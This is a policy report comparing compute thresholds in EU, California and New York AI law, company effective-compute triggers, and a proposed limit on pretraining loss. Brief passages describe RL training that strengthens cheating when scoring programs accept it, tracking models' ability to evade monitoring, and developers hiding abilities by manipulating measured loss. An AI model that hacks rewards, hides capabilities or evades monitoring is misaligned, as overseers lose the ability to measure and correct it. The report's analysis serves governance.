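The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching this threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, or change the threshold.

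California's law has two tiers. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), any developer above 10²⁶ operations of training compute must publish a brief report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must publish a safety framework and summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The committee says legislators narrowed the bill by, among other changes, dropping foundation models below the compute threshold and removing the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers, so only the legislature can now change that coverage.

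The definition in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's almost word for word. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version on March 27, 2026, as the law firm Cooley explains in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The version she signed in December 2025 also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for the distillation cost more than $5 million, but the new text has no such clause. Neither state's definition mentions synthetic data, which the EU counts toward training compute.

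President Biden's October 2023 executive order, since rescinded, required developers training models above its compute threshold to report their training plans, security measures and safety tests to the federal government. Congress has not replaced it with a law.

Exceeding the compute threshold does not count as proof of danger under any of these rules. California, for example, requires a large developer that exceeds it to define its own capability thresholds and explain how it tests for them.

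### Compute as a first filter

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued that training compute was the best available way to find models that deserve a closer look, because it correlates with capability, can be calculated before training starts, and leaves evidence that outsiders can check. They proposed that crossing a compute threshold should lead to notification and testing, and that the test results, rather than the compute figure, should inform the choice of safeguards.

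Large training runs are hard to hide because they need so much equipment. By Heim and Koessler's figure for the A100 chip, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 526,000 chip-weeks at rated speed, or about 40,000 chips for 13 weeks. Newer chips reduce that number, but a cloud provider would still notice a customer using thousands of them for months.

California's law takes similar advantages into account. The law, as recorded in AGORA's database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definition every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the definition is to apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A compute threshold does well on all three criteria, while a test score makes it hard for developers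 to tell before training whether they will be covered.

Sara Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argued that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed threshold. She pointed to small models that outperformed much larger ones, such as Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which beat the less than a year older Falcon with 180 billion. She also objected that few models in use at the time met the thresholds, so the rules did little about harms from existing systems. She recommended thresholds that adjust over time, combined with other indicators of risk.

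Comparisons such as Llama 3 with Falcon do not refute the correlation that Heim and Koessler rely on, because the two models also differ in training method. Llama 3 also trained on far more text, so the gap in compute was much smaller than the gap in size. Among models trained in the same way, more compute still helps. But Hooker's objection is strongest for regulators, who have to apply one number to models trained in many different ways.

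Calling the threshold a filter answers only half of the objection. Later tests can clear a harmless model at modest cost if the filter catches it, but a dangerous model that the filter misses may never get those tests. In the EU, the Commission can partly remedy this by designating models below the threshold, though it would first need some reason to suspect one. California and New York have no equivalent power.

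According to Epoch AI's 2025 article with Google DeepMind's policy writers, the official compute count can be misleading because it may leave out compute used for distillation and synthetic data, and always leaves out inference compute. Lawmakers could include some of these items, as the EU did with synthetic data, but each addition makes the total harder to calculate in advance and harder for outsiders to check.

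### A fixed number catches too many models and too few

As training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning forecast that 103 to 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, and that 45 to 148 will have exceeded 10²⁶ (90% intervals). They also expect the number of new models above each threshold to rise every year. A regulator that wanted to examine each new model closely would need a growing staff, and many of the models would be well behind the leaders.

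Better methods have the opposite effect, because a model below the line can do what once took a model above it. The table shows how much compute would match a 10²⁶ FLOP model from October 2023, the month of Biden's order:

| Date | If efficiency grows 3-fold a year | If it grows 6-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| October 2024 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| October 2025 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
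| October 2026 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

By October 2026, the model also falls below the EU's threshold in both columns. The direction is clear, but the real decline may be slower at the bottom of the table, since Gundlach and colleagues found that small models gained much less from better methods than large ones did.

This became a practical problem for the two states in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of that year's Claude models used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. 机器之心 reports that many were far below that threshold. A company with one model above it is still a frontier developer, so Anthropic may have to publish a safety framework. But the duties to publish a report at release and to report critical safety incidents apply only to frontier models. For other models, California only encourages developers to report incidents. A very capable Claude model could therefore be exempt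 from both duties when a weaker, less efficiently trained competitor is not.

Some of these models may still exceed the threshold under the legal definition. 机器之心 describes the figure as compute per training run, but the state laws count compute from a model's original run plus any later modification. If Anthropic built a new model by training an old one further, the total could exceed 10²⁶ even though the latest run did not. Anthropic has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether this happened.

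The disclosure is also relevant to Kumar and Manning's forecast. If developers keep improving their methods faster than they enlarge their training runs, fewer models than predicted will cross 10²⁶, and those that do may not be the most capable.

A lower threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many more ordinary ones. Kumar and Manning considered a relative threshold instead, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. Their median forecast is that it would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, which keeps the workload manageable. But a relative threshold can stop covering models that are no safer than before. By Epoch AI's estimates, Grok 4 used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and GPT-5 used 6.6 × 10²⁵. With Grok 4 as the largest run, the threshold would be 5 × 10²⁵, and GPT-5 would be above it. If another company then trained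 a model with 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and an identical copy of GPT-5 would no longer be covered.

### Effective-compute triggers in company policies

AI companies tried to avoid the problem of changing methods by using effective compute. Their early safety policies required new tests for dangerous capabilities whenever it had grown by a set factor. The last column shows how long that growth takes if effective compute increases 24-fold a year, the rate used in the previous section:

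| Policy | Growth that triggers new tests | Other trigger | Months to reach the growth trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4 times | Every 3 months | 5 |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6 times | 3 months of progress in fine-tuning | 7 |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4 times, in risk-relevant areas | 6 months of progress in fine-tuning and elicitation | 5 |

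No one has shown that an early warning of a new ability works across much more than a fourfold increase in training compute. Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method worked across a fourfold increase on MMLU, but only about a twofold increase on CommonsenseQA. A developer who tests only after every fourfold increase could therefore get no warning of some abilities before they appear.

The result also depends on how a company measures effective compute. Between GPT-4o and o1, it would have grown far more than fourfold as measured by benchmark scores, but it did not grow as measured by pretraining loss, so a company using loss would not have had to run a new test even with a twofold trigger. The time limits in the table partly make up for this, because they require new tests even when the compute estimate hasn't changed.

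Later policies rely more on releases and the calendar. OpenAI's 2025 revision applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2026 policy calls for a risk report every three to six months, a schedule that is crude but that a company can't misread.

METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for smaller developers, still uses growth in compute to trigger evaluations. It starts with cheap public benchmarks. A model needs no further examination if it scores well below the leading models of early 2024, both in general and on simple tests related to biology, hacking and AI research. The developer runs a full capability evaluation on the first model to exceed any of these scores, then repeats it after a fourfold increase in effective compute and at least every six months. Models specially trained on chemical or biological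 data go straight to the stricter measures, which covers a danger that a compute total would miss.

The template also requires the developer to write a safety case before training a larger model. This is a structured argument that the next increase in scale will not take the model past a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards. The evidence includes scaling laws for tests of hazardous capabilities, and a third party must approve the argument. Using a forecast this way is sensible for a small increase in scale with an unchanged training recipe. For a tenfold increase or a new kind of reinforcement learning, the reviewer would have little published evidence for judging whether the forecast is reliable.

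### A limit on pretraining loss

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements. A developer would promise not to train a model past a limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Because better pretraining methods lower loss, and therefore perplexity, a company could not get around such a limit just by using its compute more efficiently.

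Several people outside OpenAI welcomed the idea. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who called perplexity a natural measure for many schemes to slow AI development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, linked it to the White House Accords, in which AI companies had agreed to develop safety standards.

Pachocki himself named four difficulties. Larsen, Lifland and Westover respond to each in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026). They work at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that wants AI development to slow down.

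Loss depends on the test text and the tokenizer, so a limit of 0.70 set for OpenAI's models can't be applied directly to Anthropic's. Larsen and colleagues think an independent body could easily make a shared test set for every company. Ivanov has already done something similar for open-weight models, correcting for their tokenizers, so the measurement is feasible. Getting access to the models is harder, because companies would have to let the body run their unreleased base models, or trust it to keep the test text secret while they ran the models themselves. Mowshowitz argues that comparisons between companies can wait, because at first the most useful information is how loss changes within one company's series of models.

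A loss figure does not indicate whether a model can help with a bioweapon or an attack on a network, so nobody can derive the right limit from it. Larsen and colleagues are not very worried about this, because they think there are already enough reasons to slow down now, including poor security and immature methods for controlling AI. On that view, a limit at today's level would be enough, wherever the danger begins. That is reasonable for someone who shares their sense of urgency, but it doesn't help a government that wants to act only when a particular danger is near.

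Nobody knows the irreducible loss of the test text, so nobody can say how much more effective compute it would take to reach a given loss limit. OpenAI's best internal model has a loss of 0.732. With the scaling exponent used earlier in this report, reaching 0.70 would take 1.3 times the effective compute if the irreducible loss is zero, 2.3 times if it is 0.5, and 16 times if it is 0.65. These figures are only illustrative because the exponent comes from different text, but the smallest increase could take weeks and the largest a year. Larsen and colleagues again treat this as a question of when to apply a limit, and again answer that it should apply now.

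**Progress outside pretraining** is the most serious of the four objections, and Kaplan raised it first when he replied for Anthropic on December 4. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, his example was that GPT-4.5 has a lower pretraining loss than o3 but is less capable, so a loss limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first.

Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under such a limit. He fitted a linear formula to 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, predicting each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index from its base model's loss and its release date. At a fixed loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year in total. Gains at a fixed loss were thus 52% as fast as overall progress, so a perfectly enforced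 limit could slow progress by at most about half.

At roughly 5 points per doubling of the time horizon, the tasks that models can complete would still become 2.6 times as long over a year at a fixed loss, compared with 6.3 times as long without a limit.

Ivanov acknowledges that progress under a real limit could be faster than he estimates, because companies unable to improve their base models would put more effort into everything else. Anthropic's three Sonnet models with equal loss improved at about 16 points a year, although much of that was a one-off gain from introducing long reasoning. Larsen and colleagues think it plausible that post-training alone could turn existing base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build stronger systems within the limit. They conclude that a lasting slowdown needs other measures too, but that an incomplete limit is better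 than none.

### Gaming the limit

Kaplan's second objection is that a company could easily make its model's loss look worse without making the model weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z. It would assign a probability of zero to every token containing a Z, so its loss on ordinary text would be infinite, yet it could be extremely capable.

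A less obvious trick would be to flatten all the model's predictions. Suppose a model gives the correct next token a probability of 0.9, which is a loss of 0.11 nats. If an extra step lowers the probability to 0.7, the loss rises to 0.36 nats. The order of the candidates stays the same, so the model would still choose the same token.

An auditor could undo this trick by rescaling the predictions. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors also read the pretraining code and data, and briefly train a suspicious model further to bring out any ability its developer has hidden. They admit that some cases would be unclear. A company might have good technical reasons to change its tokenizer or to train its model to predict several tokens at once, and either change could affect the measured loss. They expect auditors to catch the worst abuses and think the companies could improve the standard as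 problems appear.

Compute thresholds also have loopholes, such as distillation. But a developer that reports a false compute figure has to make it consistent with chip purchases, electricity use and cloud records. Loss is a property of software that only the developer has, so checking it requires much deeper access to the company. Although loss is a better measure of progress than compute, a loss threshold is therefore harder to enforce.

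### Side effects of a limit

Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against people's intentions. 凤凰网科技 reports that Anthropic trains its models in thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, simulated tasks on which a model practises. The company has evidence that flawed environments helped cause some recent incidents. For instance, if a task's scoring program accepts a cheat, training will strengthen cheating.

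This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, because the limit could push companies toward reinforcement learning, which it doesn't cover and which may be more dangerous. But the objection doesn't show that total risk would rise. That depends on how much riskier an additional unit of reinforcement learning is than an additional unit of pretraining, which Kaplan's examples don't measure. Larsen and colleagues consider a related worry, that a loss limit might draw attention away from better measures. They think the value of having any working standard, which companies could later extend to post-training, outweighs this concern.

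Their own main concern is unused algorithmic progress. Under a limit, researchers would continue to discover better pretraining methods that their companies couldn't fully use. If effective compute would normally grow 24-fold in a year, lifting a one-year limit all at once could allow close to a 24-fold jump. The jump could also happen if a company broke its promise or a rival stole the new methods.

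Larsen and colleagues point out that nearly every proposal for slowing AI creates a reserve of this kind. Companies that move chips from research to other work can move them back, and companies that delay releases accumulate stronger unreleased models. A loss limit creates a somewhat smaller reserve than a limit on all capabilities, since post-training continues. They think the reserve does net harm only if the faster progress later outweighs the time gained at the start, and that raising the limit gradually would reduce that danger. They would support the proposal much more strongly if it also restricted research on pretraining methods. That would be hard to enforce, because a new method can be tested on small models and written down in a few pages.

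Kaplan wants companies to track loss along with the finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last two are much more directly related to the dangers in question, but they are also harder to measure and to write into law.

### Which uses survive

Compute remains useful as a trigger for testing. It is the only one of these measures a regulator can apply before a training run starts, and an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed danger. For these reasons, the regulator should use the EU's lower threshold, or something close to it, with METR's cheap benchmarks to keep the number of full evaluations manageable. The regulator also needs the power to examine a model that falls below the threshold but scores unusually well. California could recommend such a change within weeks, in its first annual review.

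Loss is better suited to pacing AI development than to marking the point where danger begins, because a pacing limit only has to slow progress. The evidence suggests that a loss limit would slow progress, though by half at most. The companies would still have to agree on who measures the loss and what happens to a company that exceeds the limit. According to Larsen and colleagues, Pachocki's post does not name an adjudicator.

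Neither compute nor loss is a good enough predictor of danger. O'Brien and colleagues trained models with the same compute that differed greatly in their knowledge of hazardous biology, and GPT-4o and o3 have nearly the same loss but very different abilities. Banning models above 10²⁶ FLOP, or below a loss of 0.70, on the grounds that they are dangerous would require evidence linking a specific ability to that number, and nobody has produced it.
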